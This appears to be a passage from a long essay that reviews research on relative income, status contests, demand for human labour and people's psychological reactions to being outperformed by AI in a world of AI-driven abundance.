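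There are two reasons to hesitate. First, the researchers controlled for national conditions such as economic development and institutions, and absolute income mattered again when they left these out. They suggest it was standing in for things like infrastructure and public services, which is reasonable, but an AI-rich country could buy a lot of both. Second, rank stopped predicting wellbeing when they ranked people by income adjusted for household size. They suggest this is because people compare the incomes they can see and talk about, without adjusting for how many children a neighbour has. That may be right, but the argument shouldn't rest entirely on a result that disappears under a standard adjustment.

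### How large is β compared with α?

With α + β set at 0.40, the table shows how much each of the two cases would change life satisfaction, in points out of 10, depending on how much of the 0.40 comes from comparison.

| Part of the own-income effect that is comparison | Where the figure comes from | Everyone ten times richer | Own income ×10, reference income ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comparisons between countries | +0.9 | +0.9 |
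| One sixth | Norwegian tax records, as a minimum | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| One third | Middle respondent on imagined incomes | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| One half | Break-even point, where β equals α | +0.5 | 0 |
| All | Luttmer's neighbours | 0 | −0.9 |

The top row follows from the steep slope between countries, which implies that β is zero if people compare themselves only with compatriots. Adding rank to the 2026 analysis cuts the slope on log income from 0.34 to 0.07, which would mean that comparison accounts for about four-fifths of the original slope. But the uncertainty range for the 0.07 is −0.13 to 0.27, so comparison could account for anything from a fifth to all of it.

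Published estimates of β relative to α therefore cover almost the whole possible range. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference group. *Relative Income and Subjective Well-being* compares three definitions using large surveys. The effect of comparison was largest when the reference was the income that a machine-learning model predicted for someone with that person's characteristics, and smaller when it was the median income of their demographic group. Researchers who pick the wrong group will tend to underestimate the effect. Errors in reported income bias estimates in the opposite direction. People misremember what they earn, which makes their own income look less important than it is, but such errors hardly affect an average over thousands of neighbours.

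A figure between a sixth and a half seems to fit the evidence best, mainly because the highest estimates change a lot when researchers alter the specifications. In that range, a widely shared tenfold gain would raise wellbeing by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and even people who fell far behind would usually not end up worse off. This range is a judgement based on messy evidence, and someone who trusts Luttmer's estimate more could reasonably reject it.

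β also seems to vary between societies. The University of Oxford's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide, but social capital can buffer its effects* (2026) found that the link between income rank and wellbeing was about 80% weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement than in those with the lowest. The link was more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least materialistic. Countries with high civic engagement differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that founding more community groups would make people care less about rank. But a society can evidently have a much smaller β, since some already do.

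### Whom do people compare themselves with?

Usually, the people getting a hundred times richer would not belong to the translator's reference group, although the second case assumed they did. When Card and colleagues asked employees at the Los Angeles campus what they had looked up after the e-mail, 87% of the new users had checked colleagues in their own department. Only about a quarter had checked other campuses or well-known employees such as the football coach, although those salaries were just as easy to find. For administrative staff, the effects were also weaker when the researchers compared their pay with that of the whole campus instead of their department. Professors seemed to compare themselves with a wider group.

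Similarly, Luttmer found that neighbours' earnings mattered more to people who socialised with their neighbours. So if the translator's friends, former colleagues and siblings all live on about the same income after the transition, the translator's situation is closer to the first case than to the second, even if a few owners of AI companies are unimaginably rich. The comparison would hurt more if the gains split ordinary communities, for example because some people on a street owned shares in AI companies and others did not. (Whether people also compare themselves with the machines is a separate matter, and income data cannot settle it.)

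But nearby wealth does not always hurt. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found that Americans' wellbeing and health tended to be better when the median income in their own postal district was higher, but worse when the median income across the wider metropolitan area was higher. Luttmer's areas, with well over 100,000 people each, fall between the two in size.

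The paper lists four ways other people's money can affect someone. Rich neighbours pay for better schools and parks, but they also raise the cost of living. Their success may lead a person to expect a higher income too. People may also mind being behind, or be pleased for their neighbours. Any estimate of β from local incomes combines these four effects. Abundance might change how much each one contributes, because cheap machine labour would hold down most prices but would not create more land in a popular district.

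### Is status all that people want?

A good deal of evidence counts against the much stronger conclusion some people draw from this research, that people want money only for status. In the formula, that would mean α is zero.

Someone with an α of zero would always choose the world where they have more than others, however little they have. In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, half the respondents did not choose that world for income, and about four-fifths did not for vacation. Respondents may have been giving the answer that sounded less petty, but to explain the results, they would have had to do so much more often for vacation than for praise from a supervisor.

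People also choose to help those below them. Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, asked people online to choose between two imaginary societies of seven or more members, with incomes roughly like those in the United States. Respondents preferred societies in which the poorest member had more. A person who cared only about standing would have no reason to raise the poorest member's income, and might prefer to keep it well below their own.

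Other people's success can also make people happier, if it suggests that they may soon do well themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a driver stuck in a tunnel who sees the next lane begin to move. The driver is glad at first, because their own lane should move soon, and gets angry only if it doesn't. Claudia Senik found this pattern in Russia in the 1990s, where people were more satisfied when others with similar jobs and qualifications earned more. Because the economy was so unstable, those earnings were useful information about their own prospects.

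Card and colleagues tested the same idea at the University of California. If employees had treated high salaries around them as good news about their own future, the database should have pleased the low-paid and disappointed the high-paid. The results were closer to the reverse. Card told Marketplace (2010) that there was "absolutely no evidence" of people below the median cheering up because they saw room to grow. Californian staff presumably knew their pay scales already, so they learned a lot about their relative position from a colleague's higher salary but little about their own prospects.

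How people feel about a neighbour's good fortune thus seems to depend on whether they expect to share in it. During the transition, early winners from AI might reassure people who have a credible promise of a payment or a stake, and infuriate people who don't. Once few people have careers, a neighbour's wealth would no longer be a sign that hard work pays off, and whether it gave others hope would depend almost entirely on how governments distribute the gains.

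Lotteries offer another test, because they make some people's neighbours rich at random. Card and colleagues cite a study by Peter Kuhn and others of a Dutch lottery that picks winning postcodes. People living near winners did not become less happy, but they were more likely to have a newer or better car. Perhaps people resent someone else's luck less than someone else's higher salary, which can look like a judgement of their own ability.

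Singapore Management University's *Does having more money and resources increase one's happiness* describes a meta-analysis in which people placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social status. Their rung predicted happiness beyond what income and education did. Some researchers take the importance of *perceived* standing as evidence for the strong claim. But cheerful people may rank themselves higher because they are cheerful, and the rung probably also reflects things that income misses, such as savings, debts or a secure job. The result shows that income is a poor measure of how well people think they are doing, but it cannot show that α is zero.

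### Positional arms races

Even a moderate β can make people worse off, because it gives them a reason to spend effort on getting ahead of each other. The economist Fred Hirsch made this argument in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A spectator who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Hirsch thought that much of the demand for university degrees worked like this, since a degree gets its holder a good job partly because other applicants lack one.

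Solnick gave Harvard Magazine the example of cosmetic surgery. Each person who has it raises the standard of appearance for everyone else, and if insurers paid for it, everyone might end up having operations just to look as good relative to others as they did before.

The formula shows why nobody stops. Suppose that α and β are both 0.20 and that workers can raise their income by 20% by working longer hours, at a cost in tiredness and lost free time of 0.05 points. This is how much a worker's satisfaction changes:

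| | Others keep their hours | Others work longer |
|---|---|---|
| The worker keeps their hours | 0 | −0.04 |
| The worker works longer | +0.02 | −0.01 |

The worker is better off working longer, whatever the others do. Everyone reasons the same way, so they all end up at −0.01, when they could have stayed at 0 by agreeing to keep their hours. Extra effort benefits each person individually but leaves everyone worse off whenever the wellbeing lost to the effort lies between α times and (α + β) times the logarithm of the income gain. A larger β widens that range.

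The economist Robert Frank, who has written about such contests since *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), stresses what people give up to compete. If cars and houses are more positional than leisure and safety, as the surveys suggest, people will work too much, spend too little on safety and insurance, and have too little time with their families. Competing is still reasonable for each person, since a parent who stops competing for a house near a good school gets a worse school. Frank's remedies, such as taxing consumption more steeply as it rises, therefore try to get everyone to cut back at once, so that nobody falls behind by doing it alone.

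Hirsch expected these contests to take up more of life as societies grew richer and met their basic needs. If he was right, abundance would make β matter more and α less. But *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) reports that people's satisfaction depends less on relative income, and more on absolute income, in rich countries than in poor ones. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues likewise found a weaker effect of rank in richer countries. In the 2025 study, relative income mattered less where people were more individualistic and trusted each other more, and more where incomes were more unequal. A very rich society could have either combination, so we can't tell from its wealth alone how fierce its contests would be.

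In a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, the economist Vlad Tarko argues that markets make status contests less harmful if governments don't interfere. He agrees with Hirsch and Frank that contests become more prominent as people grow richer. But his model predicts that markets will tend to break up the worst ones into many competing hierarchies, and to replace damaging contests with more useful ones for prestige. A town with a chess club, a choir and a cycling team, for example, has three top places instead of the one that a single social ladder would offer, and someone who does badly in one group can try another. Tarko thinks governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy.

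Having many groups in which to gain status helps less if people care about how their group is regarded as well as their rank within it. The best singer in the choir may not mind what the cyclists earn. But if everyone in town agrees that owning shares in an AI company is what really counts, most people will see success in anything else as second best.

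## What would people still compete for if goods were cheap?

Suppose a coastal town has 1,000 households and 100 houses with a view of the sea. If AI makes every household eight times richer, there will still be only 100 views, and the same households will probably outbid the others for them, at about eight times the price. But if a few newcomers become a thousand times richer, they can buy up those houses, and some locals will lose a view they have today even though they are eight times richer.

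Other things are in fixed supply too. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Philip Trammell, lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. A robot could copy an old painting exactly, but collectors would still want the original. Members keep exclusive memberships scarce because a club that admitted everyone would no longer be exclusive.

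The hours in a day limit how much attention people can give. Every hour of attention one person receives is an hour another person gives, so people cannot on average receive more than they give. A singer with a large audience receives far more than she gives, so others must receive less than they give.

Political influence depends on having more of it than one's opponents. Trammell describes a wider class of "contest goods", including legal services, marketing and military equipment. AI could make legal work almost free without improving anyone's chance of winning in court, because the other side would have cheap lawyers too.

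Other people's regard is only partly scarce. Friends can all respect each other, but only one of them can be the person everyone admires most.

### Would people still pay for other people?

Human involvement might also stay scarce, and unlike a sea view, it is something ordinary people could sell. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that paid human work will survive for this reason even if machines can make everything people make now. (Imas is an economist who now works at Google DeepMind.)

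Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent more of their income on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved to those industries. He expects something similar when AI makes most goods cheap. As people get richer, they will spend more on things they value because a particular person provides them, or because others cannot have them. The wish to have what others lack is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. He therefore expects spending and jobs to shift to what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. Such work already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

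Imas accepts that labour's share of total income may fall, but he does not expect it to reach zero. He also thinks his argument applies better to rich countries than to countries that depend on making commodities for them.

Some of his evidence comes from how people's spending changes as they grow richer. He cites research by Diego Comin and others in which rising incomes explained over 75% of past shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explained the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Rich people may be paying for better food and schools, which machines might one day provide, rather than for human involvement.

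Experiments test the wish for exclusivity more directly. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. Imas and Graelin Mandel also had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work, but only 21% to the value of AI-generated work.

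These results are encouraging for artists, but less so for everyone's wellbeing. If people pay double for something because others cannot have it, the extra value lasts only while someone goes without. A patient can value a nurse's kindness without anyone else being treated unkindly. Imas's relational sector includes both kinds of demand, but only demand for things like the nurse's kindness could make everyone better off.

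*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, by the American think tank EIG, gives everyday examples of people preferring human work. Craft fairs remain popular, for instance, although Amazon sells similar goods, nearly always for less. But people don't always pay for what they say they prefer. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a story written by GPT-4. They led half the readers to think an acclaimed author had written it and told the other half it came from ChatGPT.

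Readers who knew that a story came from AI rated it 0.28 SD lower than the other group did. Yet both groups offered almost the same share of a fifty-cent bonus, and almost the same amount of typing work, to read the ending. This was true even of the roughly one in three readers who said they valued human writing more. The offers were private, and anyone can copy a story, so people might still pay more for a unique object made by a person that they can show to others. But the result casts doubt on the idea that people will generally pay more for human work.

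### Will machines invent something better?

Trammell thinks preferences for human work will slow the fall in labour's share of income but not stop it. One formula from his essay can produce either outcome, depending on what machines invent:

benefit = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

*K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person, and *N* is the most benefit those goods can provide. *L* is human work per person, which stays at 1 because the number of people is limited. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the benefit of one more unit, so the formula also gives labour's share of spending.

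| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labour's share if N stays at 10 | Labour's share if N rises with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If *N*, the number of kinds of machine-made goods, stays the same, people eventually own so many of these goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly all their money on what other people provide. If inventors keep raising *N*, people always have new machine-made goods to buy.

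Trammell considers the rising *N* more realistic. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get tired of more horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Human services also take time to enjoy. Someone who prefers driverless taxis won't take one with a driver, even if it is free.

Imas replies that performers are a small part of the relational sector, and that billionaires still pay for handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. The growth of care and teaching fits his view, but it is weak evidence because customers have so far needed people for these jobs, which no machine could do.

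Demand for human work also depends on who can afford it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points out that as labour's share of income falls, fewer workers can pay extra for human work, so the remaining customers are mostly owners of capital. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise predicts that verified human involvement will become a "luxury status symbol". The translator might then teach a shareholder's children but be unable to afford a human teacher for their own. If the gains are widely shared instead, the translator and the neighbours can hire each other.

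Machines may even compete with people as companions. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 152 people to imagine misfortunes such as a father's sudden death. For each one, participants chose whether to receive a sympathetic message from a human or an AI. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI's messages higher when they chose those. The pattern held in their later studies, including one in which trained crisis responders wrote some of the human messages.

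The preference for humans supports Imas's view, but human sympathy cost the participants nothing extra, and a written message from a stranger is a poor substitute for a friend. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when they knew which was which.

Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) quotes a lawyer saying adults are already becoming dependent on AI companions. The head of one companion company told Axios that the hardest problem is stopping the companions from agreeing with whatever users say. They might comfort lonely people, but people who spend their evenings with machines have less attention for each other.

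### What living by relationships has been like

Even if human company remains valuable, people might not like a society organised around it. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier looked for past societies in which people got their standing from relationships rather than work. One was Versailles, where the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes about rank, including what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes.

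Collier's closest modern example is Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city. Only one of the women had a job. They kept to a small circle of established families and spent much of their time raising money for institutions such as the opera and hospitals. Few cared much whether this work achieved anything. One told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

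Her third case is the Italian American community in Boston's West End in the 1950s. Most of the men had jobs, but they cared more about their standing among relatives and childhood friends. They had close friendships but distrusted outsiders and people who tried to get ahead. Boys might mercilessly bully another boy for doing too well at school.

Collier does not claim that these people were miserable or had meaningless lives. She thinks people can live without work but not without respect, and that a job lets them earn respect for what they do instead of who they know. When respect depends on belonging to a group, members start to police who can join and how everyone behaves.

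Three selected cases can't show that this always happens, and each society had other reasons to be closed. The king controlled advancement at Versailles, and the West Enders were poor and had good reason to distrust employers and politicians. Collier's argument also applies less to Imas's nurses and teachers, who can earn respect through skill. But if machines take over the skilled parts of these jobs, personal connections may matter more in hiring.

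### One ladder or many?

People might have more freedom if they could choose among many ways to gain status. In *Class, Flatus, Parties*, Henry Farrell (2006) discusses Will Wilkinson's claim that people can avoid conflict over rank if the kinds of status keep multiplying. An obvious objection is that only a tenth of people can ever be in the top tenth.

Simply dividing people up does not solve this. If 1,000 people on one ladder split into ten groups of 100, each group has ten people in its top tenth, which still makes 100 in total. More people can do well only if each person takes part in several contests and cares most about their best result. If results in different contests are unrelated, the chance of being in the top tenth of at least one of *k* contests is:

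1 − 0.9^k

If a tenth of people win each contest, and winning one doesn't change the odds of winning another, the share of people who win at least one is 10% with one contest, 41% with five and 65% with ten. But if the same people win every contest, the share stays at 10% no matter how many contests there are.

People seem able to choose which contests matter to them. An essay from the Cato Institute gives the example of hippies, skaters, computer nerds and drama kids, who each thought their own group was the coolest. According to the same essay, though, people often get drawn into contests that make them unhappy and are hard to leave.

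Tarko's model gives a reason to expect more status ladders. According to the abstract of *Polycentric status contests*, he models how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. If thousands of people are bidding for a few places in a prestigious club, for example, someone can profit by starting another. As people join the new club, a place in the old one loses some of its value, so people have less reason to make large sacrifices for it.

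This mechanism works only if people are free to set up rival hierarchies and others accept them as real alternatives. It fails when no substitute is possible, as with a country's government, whose laws apply to people whatever other groups they join. Tarko blames governments for propping up single hierarchies, but a private company could do the same if it owned the only platform on which people could get noticed.

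Some new contests would also be less useful than the kind Tarko predicts. Rob Henderson, in *Some status games are worth playing*, thinks it is better for people to compete over expensive handbags than to seek status by policing what others think. Some contests benefit outsiders, as when rival scientists develop a vaccine. After the transition, machines would develop better vaccines, so human contests would benefit outsiders less often.

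*The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) models people who can gain status either by producing wealth or by fighting over existing wealth. Their choice depends partly on how secure property is and how much production they give up by fighting. If human labour produces little of value, people give up little by fighting, so keeping contests peaceful would depend more on property rights and other rules.

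### Could the owners of capital stay on top for good?

The writer L Rudolf L expects a much more rigid society, in which ownership of capital largely fixes people's rank. Today, rich people can't simply buy success, because talented workers are rare, hard to identify and often committed to their own goals. This gives talented people without money a chance to bargain, start companies and become rich.

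AI could remove people's chance to rise through talent. Once a company has built an excellent AI researcher, anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies. Investors no longer need to find a gifted founder, and people without capital lose their main way of acquiring it. Governments also have less reason to educate citizens whose work they no longer need. Everyone might still receive a comfortable income, but people's place in society would depend mainly on what their families owned when the transition happened.

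How much this would hurt depends partly on whose wealth people notice. The Californian employees who looked up salaries were mostly interested in colleagues in their own department, not the highest-paid people in the state. If people keep comparing themselves with those they know, they may not mind that the richest families never change. Average rank is also the same whether or not anyone can move up or down. But people would lose the hope of rising, which may give ambitious people much of their sense of direction.

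If Imas is right, some social mobility would remain, because a child from a poor family could still become a celebrated singer or chef. But Trammell notes that labour's share of income could stay above zero just because a few top entertainers earn a great deal, which would do little for anyone else. Governments could spread ownership of capital before workers lose their bargaining power, although current owners may resist.

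Trammell doubts that the rich would gradually spend their fortunes on competing with each other. Some rich people seek status by employing large entourages, but others seek it by owning more than their rivals. Those who keep investing will tend to get richer than those who spend, so they will own a growing share of the world's wealth.

### When wealth decides every contest

Whether Tarko's society or the more rigid one is more likely depends on how many status contests people care about, how open those contests are to newcomers, and how large the gaps in wealth become. Having ten contests makes little difference if money decides all of them. Money will decide who gets a home with a sea view, but it matters much less in a singing competition, especially if cheap AI gives everyone an excellent teacher.

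If the owners of AI companies are ten times richer than the translator, they can take the best houses but probably can't control everything else in town. If they are a million times richer, they could buy the theatre, the football league and the local newspaper, and decide who gets a place in each. Even then, rules could protect some ways of gaining status, for example by banning the sale of places in a competition. Equal wealth would not be enough to protect them, though. The West Enders were roughly equal in wealth, and they still made life hard for a boy who wanted a white-collar job.

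## How do people react when a machine does better than they do?

Singers in a competition compare themselves with each other. If an AI sings better than all of them, their ranking among themselves stays the same, but they might still think less of their own voices. Over the past decade, researchers have run experiments on whether people react to a superior machine as they would to a superior person.

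Most of these experiments build on social comparison theory. The American psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1954 that people want to know how able they are, and that they find out by comparing themselves with others when there is no objective measure. He expected people to lose interest in a comparison as the gap in ability grew. A club runner, for example, takes more notice of a slightly faster clubmate than of an Olympic champion.

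According to Reich and Teeny's *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, later research found that comparing oneself with someone better usually lowers confidence, and comparing oneself with someone worse raises it, provided the other person is moderately similar. If the other person is very similar, their success can raise confidence instead.

In the 1980s the psychologist Abraham Tesser argued that another person's success hurts most when that person is close and the skill matters to one's identity. A violinist may suffer when a sister plays the violin better, but will probably be proud if the sister wins a tennis tournament. People can protect their self-esteem by drawing away from the successful person, improving, or caring less about the skill. *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness* reports an experiment that fits this account. Comparing themselves with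 someone who did better academically made participants feel more threatened, and they also behaved less considerately towards strangers.

Schools show what happens when people are surrounded by better performers for years. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Herbert Marsh and others have found that pupils of the same ability rate that ability lower when their schoolmates are abler. In 2003, Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau reported this "big-fish-little-pond" effect in all 26 countries they examined. An AI that writes better essays than everyone in the class might act like a very able classmate, although it would leave the class ranking unchanged, whereas a pupil who moves to a selective school drops in the ranking. The studies measured how pupils rated their academic ability, not how satisfied they were with their lives.

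Better performers can also inspire people. According to *Social comparison threat and coping*, people who compare themselves with someone better can try harder if that person's success looks attainable, and give up if it doesn't. By this account, AI is unlikely to spur translators on, since few could expect to catch up with a machine that improves every few months. But if Festinger was right that people stop comparing themselves across very large gaps, a machine slightly better than a translator could hurt more than one that is vastly better.

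### Is a machine close enough to hurt?

Tesser's account suggests that being outdone by a machine should hurt less than being outdone by a friend or colleague, and several experiments support this. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) reports a study in which people exercised with human or artificial partners. One participant found it hard to feel any rivalry with an AI that could not literally walk or run, because "deep down there's nothing behind it". Pairs of people also kept up higher step counts than people paired with one type of artificial partner. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026) pooled earlier studies of games and found that people are less motivated and enjoy themselves less when they play against a computer.

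People also compete less hard against some machines. In the auction experiment in *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026), telling participants that their opponent was, or might be, a human raised the median price by 6.7% of the prize's value. Telling participants that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8%. The researchers held the opponent's actual behaviour constant. The labels mainly affected how often people raised their bids when they were already ahead, which looks more like rivalry than strategy. But a plain "AI" label had no detectable effect, so perhaps people held back because they expected an optimal player to be hard to beat.

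Still, people do not treat superior machines as neutral tools. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers in Germany asked 797 people to imagine that they had just played in a poker tournament. Participants read that they had done either as well as or worse than a human or AI opponent, then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on something unrelated. They were generally more willing to work with the AI than the human. But they trusted the AI much less if it had beaten them, and even thought it less competent. HIIG attributes this to envy, self-doubt or threatened self-esteem, and suggests that people withdraw from a superior machine as Tesser said they withdraw from a superior person. An imaginary poker game is weak evidence for that, but it is hard to see why people would think a machine less competent for beating them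 unless they were defending themselves in some way.

People may also start comparing themselves with others who use the machine, rather than with the machine itself. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) cites research suggesting that people treat their skill at using AI, and what it produces for them, as part of their own ability. They then compare what they can do with AI to what other people can do with it. If so, a translator who doesn't mind that a machine translates better may still mind that a younger colleague gets better results from it.

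### Losing a job to a robot

The best-known experiments on this question predate today's AI. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reported 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. They asked people how they would feel about robots or software replacing workers, compared with other people doing so.

Participants in one study imagined a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67% preferred human replacements when other people would lose their jobs, but only 40% did when they would lose their own. Participants also felt sadder and angrier when robots, rather than new staff, took other people's jobs, but the reverse was true for their own jobs.

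Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposing effects. Being replaced by a human threatens people's sense of worth because it implies that the employer found someone better. Being replaced by a robot threatens their sense of worth less because they compare themselves less with robots. But it makes them worry more about their economic future, because a robot could make their skills obsolete everywhere. According to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), when people imagined losing their own jobs, the threat to their sense of worth was consistently stronger than the economic worry.

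Most participants only imagined losing their jobs, but people who had recently become unemployed also minded being replaced by robots less than by other people, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). Big Think reports that a third of 296 manufacturing workers expected technology to replace them soon, and that they too would rather lose their jobs to robots than to people. Participants also felt less threatened by human replacements who relied on AI. This is some evidence against the idea that people see a colleague's AI as part of the colleague's own ability, although few people in 2019 used AI the way they do now.

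These findings are fairly encouraging for a world of abundance. Widely shared gains would remove much of the economic worry, the only way in which robots threatened people more than human replacements did. The threat to self-worth would remain, but it was milder with a robot than with a person. However, the studies only compare two ways of losing a job, so they do not show that losing it to a robot is painless. Participants were also thinking of machines that were clearly unlike colleagues. A machine that talks, jokes and remembers a customer's children might threaten people more than an industrial robot did.

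### Confidence that depends on AI being worse

So far, seeing creative work credited to AI has made people more confident in their own ability than seeing work credited to another person. Reich and Teeny ran 11 experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain between June 2024 and February 2025. In a typical experiment, everyone saw the same joke, drawing, poem or story, but the researchers told half that an AI had made it and the other half that another survey participant had. Participants then rated how confident they were that they could do better.

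The AI label raised people's confidence by 0.24 to 0.67 SD, depending on the task. One of the poems was by Robert Frost. People who thought an AI had written it rated their chances of writing a better one at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for people who thought another participant had written it. Participants rated the supposed AI as a weaker poet, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the extra confidence.

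People were also more willing to write a story themselves when the one they had read was labeled as AI-written (23.5%) than when the same story was labeled as human-written (14.5%). In another experiment, participants wrote captions for a cartoon of a mouse pointing a gun at a cat. Those who had just seen a caption labeled as AI-written thought their own were funnier, but independent judges, who did not know which group had written which captions, saw no difference.

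There was no boost when the text was a factual paragraph about rain, because people thought AI and humans wrote such paragraphs equally well. Many people already look up to AI for its knowledge. In *To ask is human, to answer divine*, Wang and Huang link awe at AI's apparent omniscience to both a drive for self-improvement and "imposter anxiety".

The boost depends on a belief about AI's creativity, which people evidently can revise. In two further experiments with 800 people each, Reich and Teeny described an AI or human creator as having more or less emotional depth or authenticity. Describing the creator as having more of these qualities lowered participants' confidence, equally for AI and human creators. The AI label still raised confidence overall.

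The quality of the work also matters. A funny caption lowered people's confidence by 1.4 points out of 7 compared with a poor one, while labelling a caption as AI-made raised it by only 0.4. If AI's captions improve by as much as the gap between the poor and funny ones, the average person who sees them will feel less confident than before, even if they still think machines have no sense of humour. If they stop thinking so, the label will no longer offset any of that loss.

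*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports two surveys in which people who used AI at least twice a week still rated the creative works they had made with its help as less creative than those they had made alone (4.5 compared with 5.4 out of 7). People may always regard creativity as something only humans truly have, but this belief can protect their confidence only if they keep underrating machines or if human work keeps some quality that machines cannot match.

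### When the machine's success pays

A better machine may also hurt because it costs people money. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, tested this by changing how a robot's performance affected the pay of the person beside it. A better machine lowers the person's expected earnings under a subtractive scheme and raises them under an additive one.

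In each of two experiments, 60 people, nearly all of them students at Cornell University, worked next to a robotic arm for ten two-minute rounds. Both counted how often the letter G appeared in strings of text and put a block in the matching bin. The robot never made a mistake, but the researchers set its speed at random, so that its expected score ranged from 5 to 45. People averaged just over 20. Each round offered a prize of up to $3.90, and the chance of winning it, in per cent, was:

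subtractive: own score − robot's score + 50

additive: own score + robot's score

Someone who scored 20 next to the slowest robot had a 65% chance under the subtractive rule and a 25% chance under the additive one. Next to the fastest robot, those chances were reversed. But under both rules, each extra correct answer raised the chance by one percentage point, so someone who cared only about money and effort would have worked just as hard however fast the robot was.

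People felt less competent when a better robot lowered their odds. For each SD increase in the robot's score, they rated their own ability at the task 0.27 SD lower under subtractive earnings, but only 0.08 SD lower under additive earnings. Their ratings were therefore about 0.9 points out of 7 lower with the fastest robot than with the slowest under subtractive earnings, and about 0.3 points lower under additive earnings. People also liked better robots less under subtractive earnings and more under additive earnings.

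They also worked slightly less hard next to a fast robot when it reduced their odds of winning, completing about 1.7 fewer strings than next to the slowest one. Under additive earnings the effect seemed to reverse, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. Dreyfuss and colleagues explain this as an effort to avoid disappointment. Someone with a 25% chance of winning does not expect much, and trying harder mostly raises their hopes. Someone with a 65% chance would be disappointed to lose, and trying harder makes that less likely. If a disappointment feels twice as strong as an equally large pleasant surprise, then in their model an extra percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.5% of the prize to the first person and 1.3% to the second.

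The experiments took place in 2018 and 2019, about nine months apart and with different students, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. The robot did one simple task, and participants rated themselves immediately after each round. Still, the results suggest that much of the discomfort of being outperformed by a machine comes from the money people lose as a result. If the translator owned a share of the machines' output, each improvement would raise their income, as it did for the students under additive earnings.

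A small loss of confidence remained even then. Both rules also gave people a reason to try, because every string they counted improved their odds. After the transition, the translator might receive a generous dividend from AI companies whether or not they translated anything. The experiments don't show how people feel when they live well off a machine's work but their own effort adds nothing.

### Lower standing in other people's eyes

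Even when people don't compare themselves with a machine, it can affect their standing among other people, for example by helping others catch up. SimanTov-Nachlieli (2024), in *More to Lose*, asked 209 business students in Israel to guess people's weight from photographs, then told them, at random, that they had done well or averagely compared with others. Next, the students learned that everyone might get to use a highly capable AI in the second round. Of those who thought they were among the best, 24% did not want the AI, compared with 11% of those who thought they were average. About a quarter of that 24% gave reasons to do with losing their lead, such as not wanting "the bad ones to be good".

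The students had no money at stake. SimanTov-Nachlieli found the same pattern among 810 American employees after telling them that the AI was right about 90% of the time. High-ranked employees were less keen on the AI whether they believed they had got 80% or only 60% of their own guesses right, so their reluctance was partly about rank and not just confidence in their own judgement. In the last of the five studies, which used an imagined workplace, the effect reversed when participants expected the ranking to stay stable.

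The differences were fairly small, and every group had a favourable attitude to the AI on average. The differences also do not imply that AI makes people worse off on average. If the best translator in an office loses their lead, the others have caught up, and the average rank cannot change. But people at the top often have more influence over what their employer or profession does, and they may resist AI most strongly when it would help their colleagues most.

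AI can also lower someone's status by managing them. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) found in five studies that people ascribe lower status to workers managed by an algorithm. In the first, 229 Americans in full-time jobs imagined an algorithm replacing their manager, and expected others to respect them less. This seems to be because people think algorithms can manage only simple work, and so assume that anyone managed by one does simple work. The effect persisted in the last study, in which participants did a brainstorming task with instructions, feedback and bonuses from GPT-3, a language model already outdated when the paper appeared.

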